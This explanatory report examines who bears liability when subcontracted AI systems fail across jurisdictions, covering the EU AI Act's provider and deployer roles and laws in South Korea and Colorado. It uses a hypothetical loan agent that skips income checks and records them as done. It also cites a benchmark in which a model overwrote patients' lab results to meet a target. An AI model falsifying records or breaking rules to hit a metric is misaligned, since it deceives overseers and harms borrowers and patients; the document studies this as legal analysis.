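# Who bears alignment failures when AI work is subcontracted across jurisdictions

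## How AI work is subcontracted and what it means to bear a failure

Companies that use artificial intelligence seldom build all of it themselves. A bank or retailer hires a technology firm, often in a country where engineers cost less. That firm rents a general-purpose model from the company that trained it and subcontracts parts of the remaining work to smaller suppliers. If the system harms people, they and the companies that helped build it may be in four different countries, and no single contract or statute covers them all. Lawyers have to work out who is liable from AI regulation, data protection law, product liability and the contracts between the firms. Even people with a good claim may be unable to collect on it abroad.

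### The chain and the work

The client contracts with a vendor to build or run an AI system, and uses the results. The vendor usually starts from a model trained by another company, the model developer, and may hire subcontractors for part of the job, such as labelling data or testing. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traced such links through more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. The researchers think of the result as a network more than a chain, because a company can be the supplier in one deal and the customer in another. Their map is probably least complete where liability is hardest to trace. It started from a list of 36 model providers and relies on news articles, press releases and company blogs, so it misses private deals. For example, a vendor in Bengaluru has little reason to announce which firm in Nairobi labels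 its data.

Labelling and grading are the most labour-intensive work in the chain. Workers label raw data (for example, marking a document as a payslip and a figure on it as the monthly salary) or score a model's answers, and developers use the scores in further training. Koebler (2026) found in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that data labellers make up a significant part of Kenya's tech workforce. One large employer, Sama, has its headquarters in San Francisco and an office in Nairobi, and has contracted with Meta and OpenAI. The workers often earn a few dollars a day and sign strict non-disclosure agreements, so after a failure there is little money to recover at this end of the chain, and the people who saw the outputs may not feel free to talk about them.

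Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to suit it to one job. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a simple case in which one organisation trains a language model and a healthcare app developer fine-tunes it. Evaluation means testing the resulting model before release and, ideally, afterwards too. A vendor can do either task itself or pay another company to do it.

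Someone also has to build the application by connecting the model to the client's databases, forms and approval rules. Itika Sharma Punit wrote in Rest of World in 2026 that India's big IT firms hope to capture this part of the AI market. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Nvidia, and Infosys has partnered with Anthropic and OpenAI. TCS reported more than $2.3 billion in annualised AI revenue for the first quarter of 2026, roughly 7.5% of its total.

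Increasingly, the vendor also runs an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act with available tools, observe the outcome and repeat. According to *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026), agents in IT service desks can already reset passwords and route tickets with little or no human help. An agent that can write to the client's records can also write a false account of its own work, unlike an older system that only produced a score for a human to read.

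### From hours to outcomes

Indian IT firms have traditionally billed for hours. That is changing, as Sai Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh (2026), in *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts as clients demand more*, reported for Reuters in August. At TCS, about 80% of contracts in the segment that covers finance, human resources and other business services now depend on outcome measures. Cognizant agreed with Daimler Truck to split the savings that AI brings. HCLTech will receive nothing from the German utility E.ON for the first year of a cloud management deal, and from the second year its pay depends on efficiency gains and business results. (The terms of the last two deals come from unnamed people familiar with them. None of the four companies confirmed them to Reuters.)

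Prices are also falling. The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized vendor, told Reuters that clients want the same work for 25% to 30% less. Contracts are getting shorter, and some clients reopen them before they expire, although an analyst at the research firm Gartner told Dhruvaraj that this is not yet widespread.

Payment terms matter for liability because they can shape what a vendor builds its agent to do. A vendor that bills by the hour loses nothing by doing a check slowly, but one whose income depends on a metric has a reason to make its agent improve that metric, and the easiest way to do so is to score the agent on it. The commercial target in the contract then becomes the technical target of the system. Reuters reported no case in which this went wrong, so the danger is an inference. It also depends on the metric. A lender that paid its vendor according to how many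 borrowers were still repaying after two years would give the vendor a good reason to check incomes, though speed and cost are much easier to measure in the first quarter.

### An invented loan desk

In a hypothetical case, a German bank pays an Indian vendor €8 million a year to screen loan applications. The vendor builds an agent on a US developer's model, for which it pays €0.6 million a year in usage fees. It hires a Kenyan firm to grade the agent's outputs and uses the grades to tune the agent. The vendor scores the agent on speed. The agent starts skipping the checks on applicants' income and recording them as done.

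These companies are invented, but researchers have observed very similar behaviour in simulations. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 simulated workplaces in which an agent has rules to follow and a performance target that gives it an incentive to break them. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The model MiniMax-M2.7 reasoned, without evidence, that the other 25 records "might be data entry errors" and overwrote their laboratory results so that those patients appeared eligible.

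Across twelve models available in spring 2026, the share of runs with intentional violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for most models. The researchers ran each scenario with two wordings, one ordering the agent to reach the target and the other only mentioning that the target was important. In 109 pairs of runs the agent broke the rules under both wordings, in 50 only under the order, and in 30 only under the softer version. A client can therefore face violations even if it never gave an improper order. The rate of violations rose in four of nine product families when the developer released a successor, although only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance.

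These figures don't predict how often a real loan desk would fail. The scenarios are synthetic, other AI models did the judging, and Li and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test. The pressure also came through the agent's instructions, whereas in the bank's case it comes through the scoring. Still, Jiang and Tang report in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that agents similarly give up safety rules when they cannot both follow them and reach the goal, and that models with stronger reasoning do so faster because they construct justifications for the violation.

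### What counts as an alignment failure

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment similarly and describes how it arises. Developers may give a system a goal that only approximates the one they have in mind, which researchers call goal misspecification. Or the system may learn the wrong lesson from sound training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The loan agent is a case of misspecification, because the bank wanted sound decisions made quickly but the score measured only speed.

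The agent that skips income checks is running, its code works as the programmers wrote it, and nobody told it to cheat. Its failure differs from three others that could occur at the same loan desk. In an outage, the US developer's servers go down and the desk processes no applications for six hours. In a coding error, a programmer misplaces a decimal point and the software reads a salary of €3,000 as €30,000. In misuse, a vendor employee instructs the agent to approve a cousin's loan.

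*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misalignment more narrowly. A system is misaligned only if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and if it does not know its outputs will cause harm, it has made a mistake. An agent that misreads a payslip would be making a mistake. One that records a check it never made would probably count as misaligned, since the paper's idea of knowing is broad enough to include a bias instilled by training. The wider definition is easier to use in law, because a court can find out what the bank and the vendor intended from emails and contracts, while how to determine what a model "knew" is a research question.

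The distinction matters because each of the other failures gives a claimant something specific to point to. An outage breaches a promised level of service, and the logs record how long it lasted. A coding error is in a line that somebody wrote and somebody else should have tested. Misuse can be traced to a person. The loan agent, however, did what its score rewarded, and every party can produce a specification and say that it followed it. The bank can say that it ordered lawful screening, and the vendor can point to its turnaround times. The Kenyan firm can show that it applied the grading instructions, and if its staff saw only finished files, they could not tell a false entry from a true one. The model developer sold access to a general model and never saw a loan application.

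That defence does little to help the vendor if it promised an income check on every application, because it broke that promise and the reason hardly matters. But if it promised only to build the system with reasonable care, the bank has to show what a careful vendor would have done differently, and there may be no settled practice to compare with because the technology is so new.

The parties can improve a specification to some extent, but *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives a reason to doubt that they can ever complete it. It treats a badly specified reward as the counterpart of an incomplete contract. Companies leave gaps in their contracts, sometimes on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate or have a court fill them later. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, where a complete contract would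 have to specify the right behaviour for every possible input. A human loan officer told to work faster understands that income checks are still required, but an agent tuned only for speed has no comparable reason to keep them. By the time a judge supplies the missing term, the lender has already made the loans.

The client may also be unable to foresee the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep what they know confidential, they may not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk arises only when their contributions are combined. The third fits the loan desk best, because a speed target, a general-purpose model and a grading contract are each ordinary things to buy.

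### Four meanings of bearing a failure

"Who bears the failure?" can mean four things, and people who argue about AI liability often have different ones in mind.

Bearing a failure can mean having had the regulatory duty to test, document or supervise the system. An authority can penalise a company for neglecting that duty even if nobody lost money. The EU AI Act, for instance, divides such duties mainly between a system's "provider" and its "deployer".

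Compensation for victims is a separate matter. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses the AI Act's obligations alongside the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to manufacturers of defective software and components. A company can comply with one of these laws and still owe money under the other. If a supervisor fines the bank, the fine does not compensate a customer who took out a loan that an honest income check would have stopped.

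The companies may also owe each other money under their contracts. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's specified losses, often from claims by outsiders. A liability cap is the most that a party must pay under a contract, usually a multiple of the contract's fees. Recourse is the right to recover some or all of a loss from another party after paying for it. If the bank pays its customers, it will seek recourse against the vendor, perhaps under an indemnity, and the cap will limit how much it recovers.

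Because liability caps are based on fees, they can have little to do with the harm. A cap of one year's fees would be €8 million for the vendor and €0.6 million for the model developer, regardless of which contributed more to the failure. Under new pricing like that in the deal between HCLTech and E.ON, with no payment for the first year, a cap equal to the fees paid over the previous twelve months would start at zero unless the contract set a minimum. The liability terms of that deal are not public.

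In the last and plainest sense, whoever is out of pocket when all the claims are over bears the failure. This need not be the party that a court or a regulator would blame. A claim can fail because the contract caps it, because the supplier has no money, or because nobody can prove whose contribution did the damage. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes four companies that respectively supply data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it, and argues that existing law makes it hard to prove each one's share. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives a technical reason for the difficulty, which is that nobody can cleanly take the system apart after fine-tuning and integration to see which company's work produced which behaviour. In the loan case, the vendor may be sure that the US model was prone to cutting corners, and the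 developer equally sure that the speed score was to blame. If neither can prove it, the vendor has no recourse and bears whatever part of the loss the bank passed on. The bank bears the rest, except for what its customers lost and never claimed.

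## Deciding who is provider and who is deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places most of its duties for AI systems on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority in a professional activity. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's definitions precise, and they are when one company builds a product and another buys it. They are harder to apply to outsourced work, because the client may own the brand while the vendor writes the code and runs the system every day.

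To assign the roles, a lawyer has to ask whether the Act covers each company, who was the provider when the system went live, who uses it, and whether anyone has taken over the provider's role since. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the answers in July 2026. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so most of the duties described here do not bind anyone before December 2027.

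### Whether the Act applies

The Act clearly covers the German bank, since it applies to any deployer established in the EU. It also covers companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU or put them into service there. Article 2(1)(c) is meant to cover an Indian vendor that might otherwise avoid both rules by keeping the agent on its own servers and sending the bank only the results. The provision extends the Act to providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows line by line that the July amendments left this wording unchanged.

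The European Commission's *Recital 22* page reproduces an explanatory passage from the Act's preamble that describes the loan desk almost exactly. A company in the EU contracts services to a company abroad, which runs a system there that would qualify as high-risk, perhaps on data lawfully sent from the EU, and returns the output. The stated aim is to prevent companies from circumventing the Act. The recital covers output "intended to be used" in the Union, but the article does not mention intent. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals are not binding on their own, though courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

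Hickman and Harper (2024), in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*, considered how far the article would reach if a court read it literally. In their example, a British design firm uses an AI image tool to make a logo for a Moroccan customer, who later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. Under a literal reading, the design firm becomes a deployer under the Act, even if it didn't know the logo would be used in the EU and its contract forbade the customer to use it there. Hickman and Harper wrote shortly before the Act's publication and hoped for clarification, but the final text kept both the article's wording and the recital's. Law firms still describe the rule differently. Bird & Bird uses the recital's version in its guide, while Freshfields uses the article's.

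The difference doesn't affect the loan desk, because the vendor knows its output is going to a German bank. It would matter to a vendor that screens loans for a bank in Singapore and learns a year later that the bank's Frankfurt branch relies on the scores. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and a cautious vendor would assume the article applies as written.

The Kenyan firm that grades the agent's outputs has no role under the Act, since it neither supplies an AI system under its own name nor uses one under its authority. The US developer trains a model, which becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The developer therefore has duties of its own if it has placed the model on the EU market, as a company with European customers will have done.

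Most of the duties also depend on the system being high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page includes credit scoring that can deny people a loan among them. The provider classifies its own system, but the national market surveillance authority can overrule that classification. The Act exempts some systems that only perform preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people. An automated assessment of an applicant's finances is profiling, so a vendor can't claim the exemption for it by arguing that its agent only prepares files for a human decision.

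### Who is the provider at launch

To be a provider under Article 3(3), a company must develop the AI system or have it developed, and must place it on the market or put it into service under its own name or trademark. A bank can therefore be the provider of its loan agent even if a vendor did all the engineering. The vendor is not the provider if it never supplied the agent under its own name.

The European Commission's published answers on general-purpose models, to which the same definition of provider applies, address when a client "has" a system developed. The company that trains a model may not be in charge of the project contractually, economically or technically, so the Commission looks case by case at whose authority the work was done under, and the contract is one factor. By the same logic, a bank that specified the income checks, paid for the build and approved the release had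 the agent developed, while a bank that subscribed to a product the vendor already sold to other lenders did not.

It can be hard to establish whose name the agent is supplied under. Loan applicants never see the agent, so an authority would have to look at the contract, the instructions for use and the login screen. This makes the test rather formal. Two vendors could do the same work and have different duties because one left its logo off the software, and a vendor that wants to avoid the provider's role has a reason to do so.

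Read strictly, the Act leaves some AI systems operated offshore without a provider. A provider must either place a system on the market, which means making it available on the Union market for the first time, or put it into service, which means supplying it for first use to the deployer or "for own use in the Union". Recital 22, however, is about systems that nobody places on the market, puts into service or uses in the Union. On this reading, Article 2(1)(c) would catch almost no offshore providers, even though it names them. A court would probably reject a reading that defeats the purpose of the rule, but the vendor could still argue that it is not a provider. That argument is much weaker if the bank's staff log in to the agent from Frankfurt, since the vendor has then supplied the system itself and not just its results.

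### Who is the deployer when the vendor runs the system

At the loan desk, the vendor's engineers start, watch and adjust the agent, and the bank receives a file with a recommendation. The Act defines a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority", and one can argue that either company fits that definition.

The bank chose this way of screening applications, can order the vendor to stop, and uses the output to help decide on loans. The vendor runs the agent on the bank's behalf, much as a cloud company runs software for a customer. The European Commission's *Article 26* page, which sets out deployers' duties, includes special rules for financial institutions, so banks can clearly be deployers under the Act. Both companies are also "operators" in Recital 22. The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor,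 and of these only deployer fits a client that just receives results.

The argument for treating the vendor as the deployer comes from the same recital, which describes the system as "used in a third country by the operator", meaning the foreign company that then hands over the output. If the vendor uses the agent and nobody uses it in the EU, the bank is only a recipient of the output. The vendor also has practical control, since its engineers can read the agent's records, rewrite its instructions and pause it.

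The safest assumption is that the vendor and the bank are both deployers, each for the part it controls, since nothing in the definition limits a system to one deployer. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system and to have competent staff oversee it. If the vendor were the only deployer, these duties would fall on a company that has no contact with the applicants, while the bank that lends them the money would owe them nothing under the article. The recital is meant to prevent that sort of circumvention, and a bank would be unwise to rely on one phrase in a recital to avoid the role. The Act does not say whether "authority" means a right under the contract or control in practice. Until someone clarifies this, a vendor that runs the agent with wide discretion should expect to have deployer duties too.

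### Who becomes the provider later

The provider's role can move after launch. Under Article 25(1), as the European Commission's *Article 25* page gives it, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
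- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Of the three rules, only the rebranding rule is subject to contracts that allocate the obligations differently. The article does not make clear whether an authority must respect that allocation or whether it binds only the companies. A bank that relabels a vendor's product and leaves the duties with the vendor should at least check that the vendor is carrying them out.

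A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the formal check, before release, that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies this test to a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. If the retailer reconfigures it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a tool that analyses videos, these changes together are probably substantial. It is much less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only extends the system to more kinds of job, retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off through a menu the vendor supplied. The answer depends heavily on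 what the initial assessment covered, so a provider that assesses a wide range of changes in advance makes its customers less likely to become providers by accident.

Suppose the bank is the provider of the loan agent and the vendor keeps tuning it after launch. The Act does not count changes in a system that continues to learn as substantial modifications, provided that the provider determined them in advance and documented them. Tuning that taught the agent to skip income checks, which nobody planned, would affect its accuracy and would probably count as a substantial modification. If the vendor did that tuning without instructions from the bank, the vendor may have become the provider as a third party, and neither company would know until somebody discovered the missing checks. The bank could still be treated as the provider if an authority decided that the vendor was acting on the bank's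 behalf.

It is sometimes unclear who has changed an AI system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. One vendor improves its risk scores for elderly patients in a routine update that it had foreseen in its assessment. The other systems use those scores, so an early-warning system on the wards may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it directly. The loan desk could face a similar problem if the US developer replaces its model with a newer version.

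Article 25(3) sets a separate rule for products such as medical devices. If an AI system is a safety component of such a product, and the manufacturer markets the two together under its own name, the manufacturer is the provider, even if an offshore vendor built the system.

### What the old provider still owes

When the role moves, the initial provider stops being the provider of that specific system. Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate closely with the new provider and give it the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments specify that this includes handing over technical documentation, allowing targeted access for testing and validation, and informing the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes".

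The duty to disclose known failure modes could be the Act's most useful provision for alignment failures. One such failure mode is a tendency to falsify records when a performance target is hard to reach. Li and colleagues have published how often several commercial models do this in simulations, so a company that supplies a system built on one of those models would find it hard to claim ignorance. But the duty covers only what is known, so a supplier that never tests for such behaviour has little to disclose. The initial provider can also invoke trade secrets, which Article 25(5) protects.

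The initial provider owes no cooperation or documents if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Schnurr asks where such a statement has to appear and whether the initial provider must back it up with technical barriers. Article 25(4) separately requires a written agreement on information and assistance, and it has no matching exception. It is therefore unclear what a supplier that has made such a statement still owes when its system becomes a component of a high-risk one. Schnurr also notes that the Act does not seem to require a company that modifies a system to tell the initial provider, which may therefore owe help to a customer without knowing that the customer has become a provider.

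### Modifying the model underneath

Tuning can also make a company the provider of the model itself, as distinct from the system built on it. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for very widespread harm). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

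Vendors often cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, and in those cases the Commission substitutes fixed figures. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

The loan desk would fall far below both thresholds. Suppose the vendor tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens (fragments of text) from graded loan files. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so the tuning would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 1/55,000 of the threshold for a model with systemic risk and about 1/550 of the other threshold. The Commission says few modifications currently meet the criterion.

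The US developer thus remains the provider of the original model, and the vendor does not become a model provider by tuning it. But computing power is a poor measure of this kind of danger, because a small amount of training on the wrong score can be enough to make an agent skip checks. If anyone has a duty under the Act to catch that, it is the provider of the high-risk system, and the computing-power threshold does not affect who that provider is.

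### When an agent drifts into a high-risk use

The rule on changed purposes works well when a company decides to change a system's purpose. In Schnurr's example, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants from their CVs. The new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the chat system. Its status is less clear if it instead gives all its employees a general assistant and some of them use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn many ordinary employers into providers.

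Schnurr's most important objection is that Article 25(1)(c) is not well suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, as can happen with agents. For example, the bank might give its staff an assistant with access to email and loan records, and an employee might ask it to help clear a backlog. If the assistant starts ranking applicants by their finances and moves the weakest to the end of the queue, it is doing something very close to credit assessment, but it is unclear who changed its intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, which have not changed, and the bank never decided to use the assistant in this way. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the company in whose environment it acts.

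Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank on regulation, as part of a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Their involvement is relevant to the paper's argument for thresholds that spare companies extra duties, but not to its point about agents, which follows from the text of the Act.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the supplier presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's marketing promotes them. According to Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked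 actions for a high-risk purpose. Under the draft, the supplier of the bank's assistant could have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

The gap remains if the supplier excluded credit assessment clearly and everywhere, because the supplier is then not responsible for a high-risk system and the bank has changed nothing. An authority could perhaps treat the bank's decision to keep the assistant running, once it knew what was happening, as the change of purpose. That would be reasonable, but the period before the discovery would still have no provider. The draft is not binding in any case. It announces separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, which are to explain when each part of Article 25(1) applies, but the Commission had not published them by early December 2026.

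### Duties, dates and fines

For high-risk systems, the provider's duties are mostly about building and checking the system, while the deployer's are about using it with care. The European Commission's answers and its page on Article 26 give the main ones:

| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks and data quality; design for accuracy, robustness and human oversight; write technical documentation; complete a conformity assessment; affix the CE mark; register the system in an EU database | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |
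| During use | Run a quality management system; keep documentation for ten years | Follow the instructions; monitor the system; ensure that input data under its control are relevant and representative; inform the people affected; keep logs |
| If a problem appears | Correct the system and inform those concerned | Inform the provider and the authority; suspend use if the system presents a risk |

If a bank complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, the Act treats its duty to monitor the system as fulfilled. The bank still has to assign people to oversee the agent and inform applicants about it.

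A provider outside the EU also has to appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out its obligations under the Act. Deployers outside the EU don't have to appoint one, so if the bank is the provider and the Indian vendor is only a deployer, the bank may be the only party in the EU that the authority can contact.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The reasons were late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standard on quality management came out that month and the rest were still in development.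 The postponement covers the whole section of the Act that contains Articles 25 and 26, so a bank whose agent misbehaves in the spring of 2027 will not yet be able to rely on the new duty to disclose known failure modes.

Systems already in service when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model of system, so one lawful early installation can cover later copies. This gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027. The exemption would help less with a loan agent that the vendor keeps retuning, because retuning could change the design significantly.

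Article 99 sets maximum fines, which national authorities or courts impose. The highest, reprinted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices such as social scoring. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaching a provider's or deployer's duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect information. The higher figure generally applies, so the 3% ceiling matters for companies with a turnover above €500 million. With a turnover of €2 billion, the Indian vendor would risk a fine of up to €60 million on a contract that earns it €8 million a year. Actual fines may be much lower.

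### Three versions of the loan desk

If the vendor sells the agent under its own brand and the bank's staff use it through a login, the vendor is the provider and the bank is a deployer. The vendor may also be a deployer, because it runs the agent. Once the rules apply, an authority investigating the skipped income checks would ask the vendor why its risk management and testing missed them. It would ask the bank who was overseeing the agent and whether that person ever compared a file with the evidence behind it. Trusting the vendor would not excuse the bank, because the bank has its own duty of oversight.

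If the agent carries the bank's brand, the vendor's duties depend on whether it built the agent to the bank's order or had already put it on the market. If the vendor built it to order, the bank has been the provider since launch under Article 3(3). The vendor was never a provider, so it owes nothing under Article 25(2), and the bank has to secure the technical information through its contract. If the agent was already on the market and the bank only relabelled it, the bank becomes the provider under the rebranding rule. It can then demand the vendor's cooperation, and the two companies may agree that the vendor keeps the provider's duties. A bank that orders a custom system is therefore worse off in this respect than one that relabels a finished product.

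In the third version, the vendor sells a general office assistant and the bank instructs it to screen loan applications. If the vendor has consistently excluded high-risk uses, the bank has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider. The exclusion probably also frees the vendor from the duty to cooperate, so the bank would have to document and assess a system it did not build, with no right under Article 25(2) to learn how it tends to fail. If the vendor has instead advertised the assistant for any business task, it would be high-risk from the start under the draft guidelines. The vendor would then remain the provider, because the rule on changed purposes covers only systems that were not already high-risk. A bank should therefore check the vendor's marketing as well as its terms of use before repurposing a general tool.

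The Kenyan firm has no duties under the Act in any of these versions. In all of them, the US developer has to document its model and inform the companies that build on it about the model's capabilities and limitations.

Who pays damages depends on the contracts and on other laws, such as product liability law, that define the roles differently from the Act. The bank may have to answer to an authority as the provider and still recover its losses from the vendor. The Act still affects compensation indirectly. Under Article 99, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* text, an authority setting a fine considers what the company did to mitigate the harm to the people affected. The bank therefore has a reason to pay its customers before it knows how much it can recover from the vendor.

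## Checking AI laws elsewhere and the outsourcing rules for banks

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply to the German bank or its vendor until December 2027, but the EU's rules on technology suppliers to financial firms have applied to the bank since January 2025. Under those rules, a bank may outsource work but still answers to its supervisor for the result. Most AI laws instead assign each company duties based on what it does, and the borrowers' location largely determines which laws apply. If the Indian vendor sells the same loan agent to lenders in Seoul, Denver and Hanoi, it will face three more ways of dividing responsibility.

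### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its "high-impact" uses, which carry stricter duties, include loan assessments (CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). The Act regulates two kinds of "AI business operator": companies that develop and supply AI, and companies that use it to provide products or services. Neither matches the EU's "deployer", who only has to use an AI system professionally to qualify. According to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the Act gives little detail on which company in the supply chain owes which duty. A decree and non-binding ministry guidelines supply much of that detail.

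김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported on a seminar in Seoul at which the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a lender that screens loan applicants with AI it built itself. The lender could argue that it provides loans and not AI, so it is neither kind of operator and need not tell applicants about the AI. Kang did not endorse this reading and wants the law clarified to rule it out. A lender that hires a vendor might try the same argument, and if it succeeded, the vendor would be the only operator.

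Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the same seminar that the Act does not adequately divide responsibility between a system's developer and the company that operates it. Jung also asked who should be responsible for a model that was sound when supplied but became defective through later training or updates. That question applies to the loan desk too, because the US model may have been sound until the vendor tuned it for speed.

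The Act also covers systems abroad that affect users or markets in Korea, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. A foreign operator with no Korean office may have to appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of the thresholds listed by the US International Trade Administration: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of a million daily Korean users. The Indian vendor, with a turnover of €2 billion, would pass the first threshold however small its Korean contract. Digital Today reports that OpenAI has said it will comply with the representative requirement.

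A representative gives the ministry a point of contact, but the penalties for noncompliance are small. A company that neglects the duties for high-impact AI risks a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and only if it ignores a corrective order, according to Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026). MLex reported when the Act took effect that the government had also promised a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines. In December 2026 a foreign vendor therefore has duties in Korea but little reason to fear a fine for neglecting them.

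### Colorado

Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it before it applied. The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, so its duties are not yet in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay them. In October's draft rules, the attorney general kept the January date and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, that this promise does not bind future enforcement.

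The statute divides duties between "developers" and "deployers" that do business in Colorado. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including lending decisions. A company that makes only a component can be a developer, so the US model developer would count if it marketed its model for credit decisions. It would not count if it had no actual knowledge that somebody had built its model into a loan system. This gives suppliers a reason not to ask what their customers are doing.

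Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations and explain how to monitor it. They must also notify deployers of updates, including changes to model parameters, that are likely to affect its outputs. These notices would help a Denver bank whose vendor retunes the loan agent every month.

Colorado's consumer rights fit the loan desk less well. They apply only after an "adverse outcome", which roughly means a refusal or materially worse terms. If the agent wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can ask for a human review. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and may not default to the system's output, so they might well discover that nobody checked the applicant's income. But an agent that skips checks will also approve people who cannot afford the loan, and they have no right to a review if the terms are normal.

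The statute's most unusual provision requires courts to divide fault for discrimination between developers and deployers, and it bars contracts from indemnifying either of them for its own discriminatory acts. If the vendor's tuning makes the agent reject more applicants from one ethnic group, and a court finds the vendor 70% at fault and the bank 30%, the vendor cannot use an indemnity to make the bank pay the 70%. A developer can still rely on an indemnity if it met its documentation duties and the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended. Both companies may also insure themselves. The provision does not apply if the skipped checks harm borrowers of every group alike, so the contract would determine who bears that loss, as usual.

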